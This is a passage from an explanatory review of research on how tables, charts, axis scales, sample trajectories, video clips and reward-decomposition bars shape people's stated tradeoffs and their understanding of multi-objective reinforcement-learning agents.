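The experiment by Jeong and colleagues built on *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017), which compared a table with a scatterplot. Its 305 participants chose between a cleaner gym and one with more varied equipment. Some also saw a decoy gym that was slightly worse than one of the two.

With the table, a decoy raised the target's share by 20 points when the target was the gym with more variety, but lowered it by 6 points when the target was the cleaner gym. With the scatterplot, a decoy raised the target's share by 3 points for the gym with more variety and 18 points for the cleaner gym. The combined effect, which is the sum of the two changes, was 14 points for the table and 21 for the scatterplot.

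Dimara and colleagues had planned to test whether the effects differed, but dropped the test because it required groups of equal size. With about 50 people per group, the standard error of the 7-point gap is roughly 13 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, with a larger effect in the table. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that decoys work in scatterplots as well as tables, but we can't reliably tell from them which display makes people more vulnerable.

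*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the display matters. Reviewers assess the plan for a registered report before the researchers have results, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable comparison afterwards. Hasan, Liu and colleagues found a robust decoy effect across their conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics, but not on whether the layout grouped the information by option or by attribute. Order could therefore be a problem for any experiment that compares a table with a scatterplot, because a table can list the options in any order, while the data fix the positions of the dots.

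The effect is less reliable when people judge the visual properties of shapes instead of comparing products. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the results for such tasks as inconsistent, with some reversals when the shapes form a triangle.

A choice among three options is also much easier than most searches of a Pareto front. In a second experiment, Dimara and colleagues showed 73 people scatterplots of lottery tickets, with the chance of winning on one axis and the prize on the other. Two tickets in each plot were undominated and had about the same expected value. The researchers placed 10 to 20 decoys near one of them, along with a few other inferior tickets. Each person saw every pair twice, once with the decoys near the safer ticket and once near the ticket with the bigger prize. Participants received real money if their tickets won.

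In 59% of pairs, people chose the safer ticket both times, and in 10% they chose the bigger prize both times. They followed the decoys in 23% of pairs and went against them in 8%. The average effect was 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). A scatterplot makes it easy to see which options dominate others. Some psychologists had expected decoys to stop working with so many options because people would no longer notice dominance, and they may be right about tables.

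It is less clear that the decoys changed anyone's tradeoff between safety and money. A dense cluster of dots attracts attention, and Dimara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have overlooked the competitor because it was off on its own. In that case the decoys affected where people looked, not their attitudes to risk. An earlier experiment by the same team with real datasets was inconclusive, which they take as a sign that the effect may be small outside artificial examples.

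Even with three options, a decoy's effect has more than one possible explanation. The decoy might make people care more about the target's strengths, which would be a true change in the stated tradeoff. Or people might choose the target because its superiority to the decoy is an easy reason to give. Jeong and colleagues note that several studies found evidence against the first explanation.

Researchers could check this for the robot by asking people who have just seen E to choose between A and the very safe policy D, without a decoy. If E made people care more about near-collisions, they should choose D more often. If E only gave them a reason to pick B, it should not affect this choice.

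### Outlining and deleting options

*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) used the same lottery tickets to test two ways of weakening the attraction effect. Unlike the earlier experiments, its experiments tested the difference between effects directly.

The first change put an orange outline around the undominated tickets. The decoy effect was 11 points without the outlines and 5 points with them. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a 1-point increase to a 12-point reduction, so the outlines probably helped, but the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers also told the people who saw outlines that the outlined tickets were the best ones and that none of them was a wrong answer, so the instructions may have contributed to the result.

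In the other experiment, some participants had to delete the tickets they didn't want until only one was left, while others just clicked on their choice. The effect was 1.3 points with deletion and 8 points without. Here the interval for the difference was 2 to 11 points, which is much stronger evidence. The choices took about 14 minutes with deletion and 6.5 minutes without.

Dimara and colleagues expected people to delete the decoys and then compare the two good tickets, the target and the competitor. But in 65% of trials, participants deleted one of those two while at least one decoy remained. Some people seem to have decided early and then deleted the rest mechanically. Deletion might have worked simply by slowing people down.

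Deletion also changes the response format, because people reject options instead of choosing one. Deletion could be a good feature in a tool for selecting policies, but this experiment does not show that displaying the same options differently would have the same benefit.

### Emphasising one objective

Designers can also make one objective more prominent than the others without adding any options. An online experiment tested this with 153 participants and two cities, each with 50 hotels described by price, distance from the centre, cleanliness, service and breakfast. Participants stated their priorities, then chose one hotel using parallel coordinates and another using a scatterplot matrix. One group saw their top criterion in blue, a second saw the axes for their top criterion at double length, and a third saw no emphasis.

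The researchers measured priorities with swing weighting, in which people rate how much they value improving each criterion from its worst available level to its best. For the robot, suppose somebody gives 100 points to cutting near-collisions from 2 to 0.25, and 50 points to cutting a trip from 16 minutes to 10. Avoiding one near-collision is then worth about 57 points and saving one minute about 8.3, which implies that this person would accept about 6.9 extra minutes to avoid one near-collision. Swing weighting is more informative than importance ratings, which don't specify how big an improvement people should have in mind.

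The researchers divided the score of each person's chosen hotel by the score of the best hotel available. With parallel coordinates, the average was 0.135 higher for people who saw the blue emphasis than for those who saw none, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference was 0.043. Their average was almost 0.80, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 in the other conditions. Longer axes had no clear effect, and neither kind of emphasis clearly helped with scatterplot matrices. Since everyone used parallel coordinates for Berlin and scatterplot matrices for London, differences between the two charts could partly reflect the hotels in each city.

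People in the blue group chose more in line with priorities they had already stated, which looks like an effect of format on accuracy. But the chart always emphasised the criterion each person cared about most, and the hotels they chose also scored better on that criterion. Although the experiment didn't test this, colouring near-collisions blue for everyone might lead people who care mainly about speed to choose safer policies than they would otherwise want.

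Colour can also help people see which values are better. In *Qualitatively Coherent Representation Makes Decision-Making Easier with Binary-Colored Multi-Attribute Tables*, Morii, Ideno and colleagues (2017) asked students to choose audio players from tables of black and white cells. Students decided faster when black always marked the better value than when it always marked the larger number or always the smaller one, though this doesn't show that the colouring changed which players they chose. Marking the better value could also matter for policies where higher is better on some objectives and lower is better on others, like those in Tezcan's confusing stacked bars.

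### Stretching an axis

The most direct evidence that a chart can change a stated tradeoff comes from experiments that changed only the scale of its axes. Imagine a scatterplot of policies A and B with both axes 10 cm long. The designer could choose either of these ranges:

| Minutes axis | Near-collisions axis | Distance between A and B in minutes | Distance between A and B in near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
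| 8 to 16 | 0 to 15 | 5 cm | 1 cm |
| 0 to 40 | 0 to 3 | 1 cm | 5 cm |

In the first chart, A looks much faster than B and about as safe. In the second, B looks much safer and hardly any slower.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Graph Scale on Risky Choice*, showed students pairs of bets in charts like these. One pair was an 80% chance of ¥50 and a 40% chance of ¥100, which have the same expected value. The share of students choosing the bet with the higher chance of winning was 62% when the chart compressed the probability axis and 73% when it compressed the money axis. For three other pairs, that share rose from 41% to 60%, from 55% to 70% and from 44% to 68%. These three differences were statistically significant, while the evidence for the first pair was weaker.

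They then repeated the first pair with 140 students who had taken statistics courses and told them that six people would play their chosen bet for real money. The shares were 57% and 74%. If two charts of the robot's policies produced the same shares for A, the learner would estimate 2.48 minutes per near-collision from one chart and 1.97 from the other.

The scale had a less consistent effect when one bet had a higher expected value. About 86% of people chose the bet with the likelier win with either chart when that bet had the higher expected value. When the bet with the larger prize had the higher expected value, 6% chose the likelier win with one chart and 24% with the other. People therefore took the numbers into account, but the distances on the page still affected some of their choices.

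These experiments are more informative about tradeoffs than comparisons between tables and parallel coordinates are, because they kept the chart type, options and question the same and randomly assigned participants to a scale. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because stretching the probability axis moved two of the shares from below 50% to well above it. Misreading is harder to rule out, because Sun and colleagues did not report asking participants what the probabilities and prizes were.

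Experiments with ratings have found a similar pattern. In *Attribute salience in graphical representations affects evaluation* (Sun, Li and Bonini, 2010), students rated two scholarships, one with a shorter wait and one with more money. When the chart stretched the waiting-time axis, the scholarship with the shorter wait scored 6.9 out of 9 and the other scored 6.0. When it stretched the money axis, they scored 6.3 and 6.2 respectively. This study did test the interaction between the stretched axis and the scholarship, and found it significant.

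They also asked students to rate four job candidates on technical knowledge and human relations. Changing the scale affected the ratings of the two candidates who were strong on one and weak on the other, but had no clear effect on those of the two more balanced candidates. This suggests that the choice of scale most affects how people judge policies at the ends of a Pareto front. In another experiment, Sun, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Graph‐Framing Effects in Decision Making*, also changed people's preferences by altering the graphs while keeping the words and numbers the same.

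One possible reason is that people take a longer axis as a sign that the objective matters more. Sun and colleagues tested this by repeating the scholarship experiment and asking students how important money and time were. They also kept the number of tick marks constant and varied which attribute was on the horizontal axis. The scale still affected the ratings of the scholarships, but students who saw the stretched money axis did not rate money as more important and, if anything, rated it slightly lower.

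A chart can apparently change which option people favour without changing how important they say each objective is. This is a problem for experiments that use self-reported priorities to judge choices. Researchers would miss the effect if they asked only about importance, and would conclude that the weight people gave each objective had changed if they looked only at choices.

An inferior option could also affect choices by stretching an axis. Suppose charting software fits each axis to the data, and the engineers add a policy F with 15 minutes per trip and 6 near-collisions, which is worse than both A and B on both measures. According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier research found that such options did not significantly affect preferences, so F should matter little in a table. But in a chart, F would shrink the gap in near-collisions between A and B from 100% of its axis to 27%, while the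 gap in minutes would still fill 80% of its axis. If people respond to those distances as Sun's participants did, more of them would choose A.

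## Average values against sample trajectories

The tables and charts discussed so far give each policy's average result on every objective. Engineers can instead show people trajectories, the individual runs behind those averages, such as single trips by the delivery robot. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for learning a person's weights that works with either format.

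In one version, the person compares two policies written out in full. Shao and colleagues admit that such policies are hard to interpret, since few people could judge a car's safety from a list of actions such as "turning left". But they assume that the person's answers depend only on the policies' value vectors, so in theory a table of averages would work just as well.

In the other version, the person compares two small sets of trajectories, with a percentage showing how likely each trajectory is. Shao and colleagues use a trip to the airport as an example. Driving has a 90% chance of taking 40 minutes and a 10% chance of taking 3 hours because of an accident. The subway always takes an hour. The percentages matter because one trajectory is a poor guide to a policy. If one policy produces good and bad runs at random and another always produces mediocre ones, the result of comparing one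 run from each depends mostly on whether the first policy's run was good or bad.

### Rebuilding an average from a few trips

In a weighted set, the percentages must add up to 100%, every trajectory must be possible under the policy, and the weighted average of the trajectories must equal the policy's value vector exactly. With $k$ objectives, at most $k+1$ trajectories are needed.

For example, suppose policy A, which averages 10 minutes per trip and 2 near-collisions per 100 trips, produces four kinds of trip:

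| Kind of trip | Minutes | Near-collisions | True share | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 | 0 | 40% | – | 49% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 18% | 98% | – |
| Slow | 12 | 0 | 40% | – | 49% |
| Near-collision | 10 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A quick trip and a slow trip together take as long as two ordinary ones. Engineers can therefore replace the quick and slow trips with ordinary ones (Set 1), or replace ordinary trips with quick and slow ones (Set 2), without changing the averages of 10 minutes per trip and 2 near-collisions per 100 trips.

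Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that a swap like this is always possible when there are more than $k+1$ trajectories. Take any $k+2$ of them, and let $R_i$ be the list of total rewards from trajectory $i$. There are always adjustments $c_i$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_i c_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i c_i R_i = 0,$$

because this is a system of $k+1$ equations with $k+2$ unknowns. Adding any multiple of the adjustments to the percentages changes neither their total nor the average. The engineers increase the multiple until one percentage reaches zero, drop that trajectory, and repeat until $k+1$ remain.

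A person with linear preferences scores each run by a weighted sum of its results. If $w$ is that person's list of weights and $p_i$ is the share of trajectory $i$, the set's average score is

$$\sum_i p_i \,(w \cdot R_i) = w \cdot \sum_i p_i R_i = w \cdot V(\pi).$$

This equals the score of the value vector for any weights. So for this person, the set and the averages carry the same information about which policy is better.

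The number of possible trajectories can grow exponentially with their length, so listing them all is usually impractical. Shao and colleagues avoid this by building the trajectories one step at a time and removing the surplus after every step. For the 11 objectives in Amsterdam, this would leave at most 12 trajectories per traffic setting. People may not find 12 weighted clips easier to judge than 11 numbers.

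### Learning the weights from comparisons

The user first compares the best policy for each objective, and the favourite becomes the benchmark. The algorithm then selects other policies whose value vectors are not combinations of those it already has. The user compares each one with a gamble between the benchmark and doing nothing, and the algorithm adjusts the odds until the user has no clear preference.

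Suppose the benchmark scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, and another policy scores 4 and 6, where higher is better. The weight on speed is fixed at 1, and $w$ is the weight on safety. If the user has no preference between the other policy and a 70% chance of the benchmark, then $0.7 \times 10 = 4 + 6w$, so $w$ is 0.5. With more objectives, the algorithm needs more of these ratios and solves the equations together.

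The method needs on the order of $k \log(k/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in score that the user fails to notice. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds only about one comparison per ratio. Under the better of the method's two guarantees, the final policy's score falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times $k^{13/6}\varepsilon^{1/3}$. Because of the cube root, the bound doubles if a display makes $\varepsilon$ eight times as large.

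These guarantees apply to a user who:

- scores a policy by a fixed weighted sum of its average results, with no negative weights
- always names the better policy when the scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and otherwise calls the two indistinguishable
- gives the same answer, with the same $\varepsilon$, whether the display is a complete policy or a weighted set
- treats doing nothing as worth exactly zero, and a 70% chance of a policy as worth 70% of that policy.

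Assuming that people give the same answer for both displays rules out a format effect. The proof shows that the displays contain the same information for a linear user, but experiments are needed to test whether people respond to them in the same way.

Real users may also be unable to choose for reasons this model leaves out. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people label two trajectories as incomparable when each is better on a different objective, which is different from finding them equally good. Shao's algorithm would treat "I can't decide" as "indistinguishable" and stop adjusting the odds. If a user couldn't choose at any odds between 50% and 90%, the estimated weight on safety could be anything from 0.17 to 0.83.

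Drago and colleagues keep these answers as information about where objectives conflict. The drawback is that their learner, which must also infer the objectives, can't determine them uniquely when there are three or more, even with unlimited answers.

### When each run matters

Averages and trajectories aren't equivalent for people whose preferences aren't linear. For example, a truck that takes food and water to a village could follow one of two policies. Under policy G, it always delivers 5 crates of each. Under policy H, it delivers either 10 crates of food or 10 crates of water, with equal probability. Both policies average 5 crates of each, so they look identical in a table of averages.

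Now suppose the villagers need both, and a delivery is worth the number of crates of food multiplied by the number of crates of water. Every delivery under G is worth 25 and every delivery under H is worth 0. There are two ways to value H:

$$u(E[R]) = 5 \times 5 = 25, \qquad E[u(R)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 \times 10) = 0$$

Here $R$ is the result of one run, and the function $u$ gives its value. The first expression is the value of the average outcome, and the second is the average of the outcomes' values. They always agree when $u$ is a weighted sum but can differ greatly when it isn't.

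According to Hayes and colleagues, the right choice depends on how people will use the policy. A commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines each late arrival, each journey matters separately. A patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment. Similarly, G and H are about equally good for a village that can store food and water for months, but G is much better for one that can't.

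Someone who is indifferent between G and H in a table can therefore pick G after seeing the trajectories without having made a mistake or changed priorities. Similarly, in the airport example, driving takes 54 minutes on average, so a linear user who cares only about time would drive rather than take the subway. But a traveller whose flight leaves in two hours has good reason to take the subway.

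A learner that assumes a weighted sum can estimate badly wrong weights from such choices. Suppose that whenever policy H delivers water, it delivers 12 crates instead of 10, which raises its average to (5, 6). If 80% of people still choose G, the logistic learner will estimate a weight of −1.39 on water relative to 1 on food, as though people wanted less water. Engineers might never collect these choices, because H now dominates G on the averages and they would probably discard G before showing anyone the options.

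Hayes and colleagues note that most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning optimises the value of the average outcome, and that many training methods don't work when the goal is to optimise the average value of individual outcomes. So the candidate policies may suit people who care about averages, whichever display the engineers use.

Weighted sets show some of the variation between runs, but they can distort it. If customers count any trip over 11 minutes as late, 40% of policy A's trips are late, but none are late in Set 1 and 49% are late in Set 2. Someone who cares about punctuality could reject A after seeing Set 2 and choose it after seeing Set 1, although both sets match A's averages exactly. This would be a format effect on accuracy. Engineers could prevent it by making lateness a third objective, which would require at most one more trip in the set, but they would have to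 know beforehand that people care about lateness.

### Rare events in a handful of clips

Random clips don't have this problem, because a large enough sample reproduces every feature of a policy, but few people will watch that many. If a policy crashes in 1% of runs, ten random clips have about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of showing no crash. Viewers who do see a crash will see one in at least 10% of their clips, which is at least ten times the true rate.

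A viewer would have to watch about 300 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The viewer would need even more, about 860 trips each of A and B, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in near-collisions between them at the usual 5% significance level.

Shao and colleagues reject random samples because users who care only about safety are unlikely to see any unsafe runs in them. This is true even of a moderately large sample, which will probably give nearly the right average on every objective. A weighted set always includes a crash if the policy ever crashes and crashes count as one of the objectives.

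Random clips can also hide large differences in people's priorities. Suppose policy J crashes in 1% of runs, while policy K never crashes but takes 2 minutes longer per trip. Anna would accept 5 extra minutes on every trip to avoid one crash per 100 trips, and Ben would accept only 1 extra minute. If they see these figures in a table, Anna should choose K and Ben should choose J.

If both groups instead watch ten random clips of each policy and assume the crash rate in the clips is the true rate, about 90% of each group will see no crash and choose J. The rest will see a crash rate of at least 10%, which even people like Ben would give up 10 minutes to avoid, so they will choose K. The learner will get the same result from both groups, with about 90% choosing J, although one group cares five times as much about crashes as the other.

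Careful viewers could allow for the small sample. Ten clips without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Whether people do allow for this is partly a psychological question.

### Choices from description and from experience

Psychologists have studied this question mostly with gambles. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, divided 100 students into two groups. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from one of the gambles. These students could click as often as they liked before making a choice for real money.

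The results for four of the six problems, with outcomes in points, were:

| Riskier option | Alternative | Chose riskier option, description | Chose riskier option, experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |

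The average difference across all six problems was 36 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 25 people, but in every problem rare outcomes had less influence on people who had sampled the gambles than on people who had read about them. The gamble with a rare loss is the most similar to a policy that occasionally crashes, and twice as many people accepted it after sampling as after reading about it.

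Much of this was probably because students saw inaccurate samples of the outcomes. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. When the gamble was a 10% chance of winning 32, only 1 of the 19 students who saw the prize less often than expected chose it, compared with 4 of the other 6.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined data from more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. They found a much smaller average gap than in the original experiment. It was 9.7 points when measured by choices that fit giving rare events less influence after sampling, and 13.4 points when measured by how often people chose what a standard theory of choice from descriptions predicts. In that theory, rare events count for more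 than their probabilities.

The average combines types of problem with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but when both options were risky it nearly disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. If this carries over to policies, clips should distort a choice between J and K, where one policy never crashes, more than a choice between A and B, where both have near-collisions. A 20-point shift would be as large as the one between the table and the videos in the original robot example.

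Small samples also made options look more different than they were. In the choices from experience, the two options' average payoffs typically differed by about 40% of the larger average, compared with 19% in the choices from description. People who watch a few clips might choose decisively between policies that are nearly equal, and a learner that uses the true averages could wrongly infer a strong preference.

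### Whether better samples would close the gap

In 36% of the trials where people decided how much to sample, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Wulff and colleagues conclude that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap, but not the only one. In studies that reduced or eliminated sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times, the gap still averaged 14.8 points. The gap also persisted in trials where the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities.

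Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reached a different conclusion. In two reanalyses and three new experiments, they found that the gap consistently reversed after they controlled for sampling biases. The type of problem may explain part of the disagreement. Wulff and colleagues found signs of a remaining difference in how people weight probabilities mainly when one option was safe, whereas Glöckner and colleagues contributed many of the meta-analysis's choices between two risky options.

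The gap may also depend on how well people learn the full distribution of outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) reports that people in one learning task preferred options with rare good outcomes to options with rare bad ones, as people usually do when they read descriptions. In another task, which gave them less chance to learn the full distribution, they showed the opposite preference. If this explanation is right, a well-designed set of clips might produce much the same choices as a table.

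It is fairly safe to say that small random samples reduce accuracy, but the evidence is mixed on whether experience also changes how people weigh a risk they perceive accurately. Either effect could disrupt Shao's method, because it repeatedly asks users to compare a policy with a gamble that might yield nothing. Suppose a user's true weight on safety is 0.5, so that a 70% chance of the benchmark should be as attractive as the other policy. If the user reads a description of the gamble, dislikes the risk of getting nothing and demands an 80% chance, the algorithm will estimate a weight of 0.67. If the user instead watches sample runs, underestimates that risk and accepts a 60% chance, the estimate will be 0.33. The two displays would then produce weights that differ by a factor of two, even though the user values safety the same in both cases.

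Gambling experiments are only a rough model of watching policies. A crash on video is more vivid than a zero on a screen, so people might give it more weight even if they know how rare it is. Engineers also usually decide how many random clips to show, whereas most participants in the experiments decided when to stop. Wulff and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to the most recent outcomes only when they controlled the stopping point, so showing a fixed number of clips might avoid that bias.

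Researchers could separate the effect of missing information from a change in preferences by pairing participants. One person would watch random clips of two policies, and the other would read a table of the results in those same clips. Two studies of gambles that used this design found gaps of 4.8 and 10 points. This design can understate the effect of the display format, because when the first person never sees the rare event, the second may face an obvious choice between two apparently certain outcomes. Researchers comparing policies should therefore report results separately for pairs whose clips include a crash.

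## An agent's priorities read from video clips and from reward bars

Engineers can show the most informative clips of an agent instead of random ones, or chart the rewards the agent expects from its actions. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared these approaches in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with different priorities and asked people to identify each agent's priorities.

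### Agents with different priorities

In one game, the agent drives a car on a multi-lane highway. It earns rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-hand lane, while a crash costs 3 points and ends the run. Septon and colleagues trained four agents:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
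| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The other game was Pacman, where the agent eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. A normal pill is worth 1 point and a power pill 5. After eating a power pill, the agent can briefly eat ghosts for 20 to 160 points each. It loses 10 points if it dies. The researchers multiplied these rewards by different weights to produce one agent that favoured normal pills, one that favoured power pills and one that favoured ghosts.

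The Pacman agent that favoured normal pills did so because the maze contains so many of them, even though each is worth the least. Its weights were the same for everything. The weights were therefore a poor guide to the agents' priorities, and the researchers determined the correct answers by studying each agent's actions and expected rewards over several full games.

### How reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS work

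Both displays rely on Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its usual policy. To draw reward bars, engineers train the agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each objective $c$. The agent takes the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar shows one $Q_c$, an estimate the agent uses to choose its actions. Many other explanation methods instead reconstruct an agent's reasons after training.

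Suppose a delivery robot reaches a busy crossing. Going straight takes 10 minutes with a 2% chance of a near-collision, and a detour takes 14 minutes with a 0.5% chance. One robot's reward function counts a near-collision as 240 lost minutes, and a more cautious robot's counts it as 960.

| Robot | Action | Time bar | Near-collision bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | Straight on (chosen) | −10 | −4.8 | −14.8 |
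| Less cautious | Detour | −14 | −1.2 | −15.2 |
| More cautious | Straight on | −10 | −19.2 | −29.2 |
| More cautious | Detour (chosen) | −14 | −4.8 | −18.8 |

Someone who sees the bars for both actions can easily tell the robots apart. The detour shortens the near-collision bar by 3.6 for one robot and by 14.4 for the other, and adds the same amount of time for both. But the bars for the chosen action alone are misleading. The near-collision bars are equally long, and the more cautious robot has the longer time bar, so it appears to give safety less weight. This happens because a bar's length depends on both how much of something the agent expects and how heavily the agent weighs it, and a cautious robot expects few near-collisions. Participants saw bars for every action in the highway game but only for the chosen action in Pacman.

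HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, builds a policy summary from the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It scores each situation by the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Septon and colleagues ran each highway agent 2,000 times and kept the eight moments with the largest gaps. For Pacman they kept five, and used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, because several of the game's nine actions are redundant and always have low Q-values. They also avoided moments that looked very similar.

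At the crossing, the gap is 0.4 for the less cautious robot and 10.4 for the more cautious one, so HIGHLIGHTS would be much more likely to include the crossing in the more cautious robot's summary. A viewer might then see the more cautious robot surrounded by pedestrians and the less cautious one on empty pavements. Because the method selects moments that make a large difference to the agent's own reward, it can leave out what the viewer is worried about.

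### Bars compared with clips

Septon and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays, and analysed 127 people for the highway game and 159 for Pacman.

| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | Short videos | Short videos |
| With reward bars | Still images and bars | Still images and bars |

For each pair of objectives, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. Both groups that saw reward bars gave significantly more correct answers than both groups that did not (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway game and below 0.001 for Pacman).

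Selecting which moments to show helped less. Among people who saw videos, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy in Pacman (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference in the highway game, perhaps because cars on a highway can't behave in many different ways. Among people who saw bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant overall difference in either game.

HIGHLIGHTS seemed more useful for agents whose top two priorities were close. Septon and colleagues give success rates for two of these agents:

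| Display | Fast and Furious | Ghost-eating Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random images with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS images with bars | 55% | 31% |

For Fast and Furious, the evidence for an extra benefit from HIGHLIGHTS is weak. The 95% intervals for the two groups with bars were 34% to 54% and 41% to 69%, which implies a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference. Septon and colleagues report no separate figures for Dazed and Confused, whose top two rewards were also 8 and 5.

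For the ghost-eating agent, people did about as well with HIGHLIGHTS videos as with HIGHLIGHTS images and bars. This is probably because ghosts are edible only briefly, so a randomly chosen moment rarely shows how the agent behaves when it could eat one.

The comparison between bars and no bars is confounded because people with bars saw still images and people without them saw videos. The researchers avoided combining bars with video because the bars change from moment to moment, and an earlier study had suggested that people find such details hard to read in a moving picture. Still images may have made the task harder by removing context, in which case the results understate how useful bars are. But they may also have made it easier by giving people time to study each scene. A group that saw still images without bars would have helped separate these effects.

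The task also favoured the bars, because they displayed the agents' expected rewards, which the researchers had used to help determine the correct answers in Pacman. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that bars may have suited the task too well.

Participants barely noticed the benefit. In the highway game, their satisfaction and confidence didn't differ between displays. In Pacman, satisfaction averaged about 5.4 out of 7 with either bars or HIGHLIGHTS videos, and 4.9 with random videos. As with the charts in earlier sections, how much people liked a display was a poor guide to what they understood from it.

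### Showing the action not taken

A clip shows what an agent did but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tried to fix this with a method called COViz. At a given moment, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for seven steps. The video shows the agent's actual car in green and a red rectangle that moves away from it to show where the car would have gone.

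COViz needs a different way to select moments. When Amitai and colleagues used gaps between Q-values, the car tended to return to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost the same. They instead compared where the paths ended:

$$I(s) = \left| V(s_{\text{real}}) - V(s_{\text{alternative}}) \right|$$

Here $V$ is the future reward the agent expects from the situation at the end of each path.

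Amitai and colleagues tested COViz with three of the highway agents. In Study 1, each of 115 participants saw one kind of display for all three agents. In Study 2, each of 49 participants saw a different display for each agent.

| Display | Correct answers, Study 1 | Correct answers, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

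The combination was significantly better than every other display. COViz and bars did not differ significantly in either study. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) describes an earlier version of the two studies in which people could again answer that the agent was indifferent. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so people who saw only the summary clips did no better than chance.

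These studies also make the earlier confound less worrying. In Study 1, adding bars to COViz videos raised accuracy from 42% to 64%, and both groups saw videos, so still images can't explain the gain. It is less clear how much the videos added to the bars, because the bars-only display covered just the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for both actions. Bars for the rejected action can reveal a lot about priorities, as the crossing example shows, so they may account for part of the improvement over bars alone.

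In Study 2, participants ranked the displays. 57% ranked COViz first, and 53% ranked the combination last, even though it led to the most accurate answers. One participant found the combination "too confusing".

### Reading an agent's tradeoff and stating one's own

Participants in these experiments had to say whether an agent put speed ahead of changing lanes. Every question had a correct answer, so the experiments measured accuracy. Participants were not asked which they would prefer themselves, but people have to read a policy correctly before their choices can reveal their own tradeoffs.

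Knowing an agent's priorities is also different from knowing its results. A badly trained robot could put a heavy weight on safety and still have many near-collisions. Somebody choosing a robot should care mainly about the near-collisions, but the participants did not have to estimate results like these.

Misreading can still change the tradeoff a learner infers. Suppose people choose between policy A (10-minute trips with 2 near-collisions per 100 trips) and policy B (14-minute trips with 0.5 near-collisions per 100 trips). Everyone reads the policies correctly with one display, but 20% of people mix them up with the other.

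| True weight on a near-collision | Share choosing A, all correct | Share choosing A, 20% mix-ups | Weight the learner reports with mix-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 75% | 1.92 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3% | 22% | 3.52 minutes |

The mix-ups make people with strong, opposite priorities look more moderate and more alike. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but people in the highway and Pacman studies often misidentified the objective an agent put first.

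### Summaries of a whole Pareto front

Septon's participants studied one agent at a time, but someone choosing from a Pareto front may face dozens of policies. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) used HIGHLIGHTS to group such policies by behaviour as well as by average results. It represented each policy by its five most important moments and measured how much those moments differed from another policy's.

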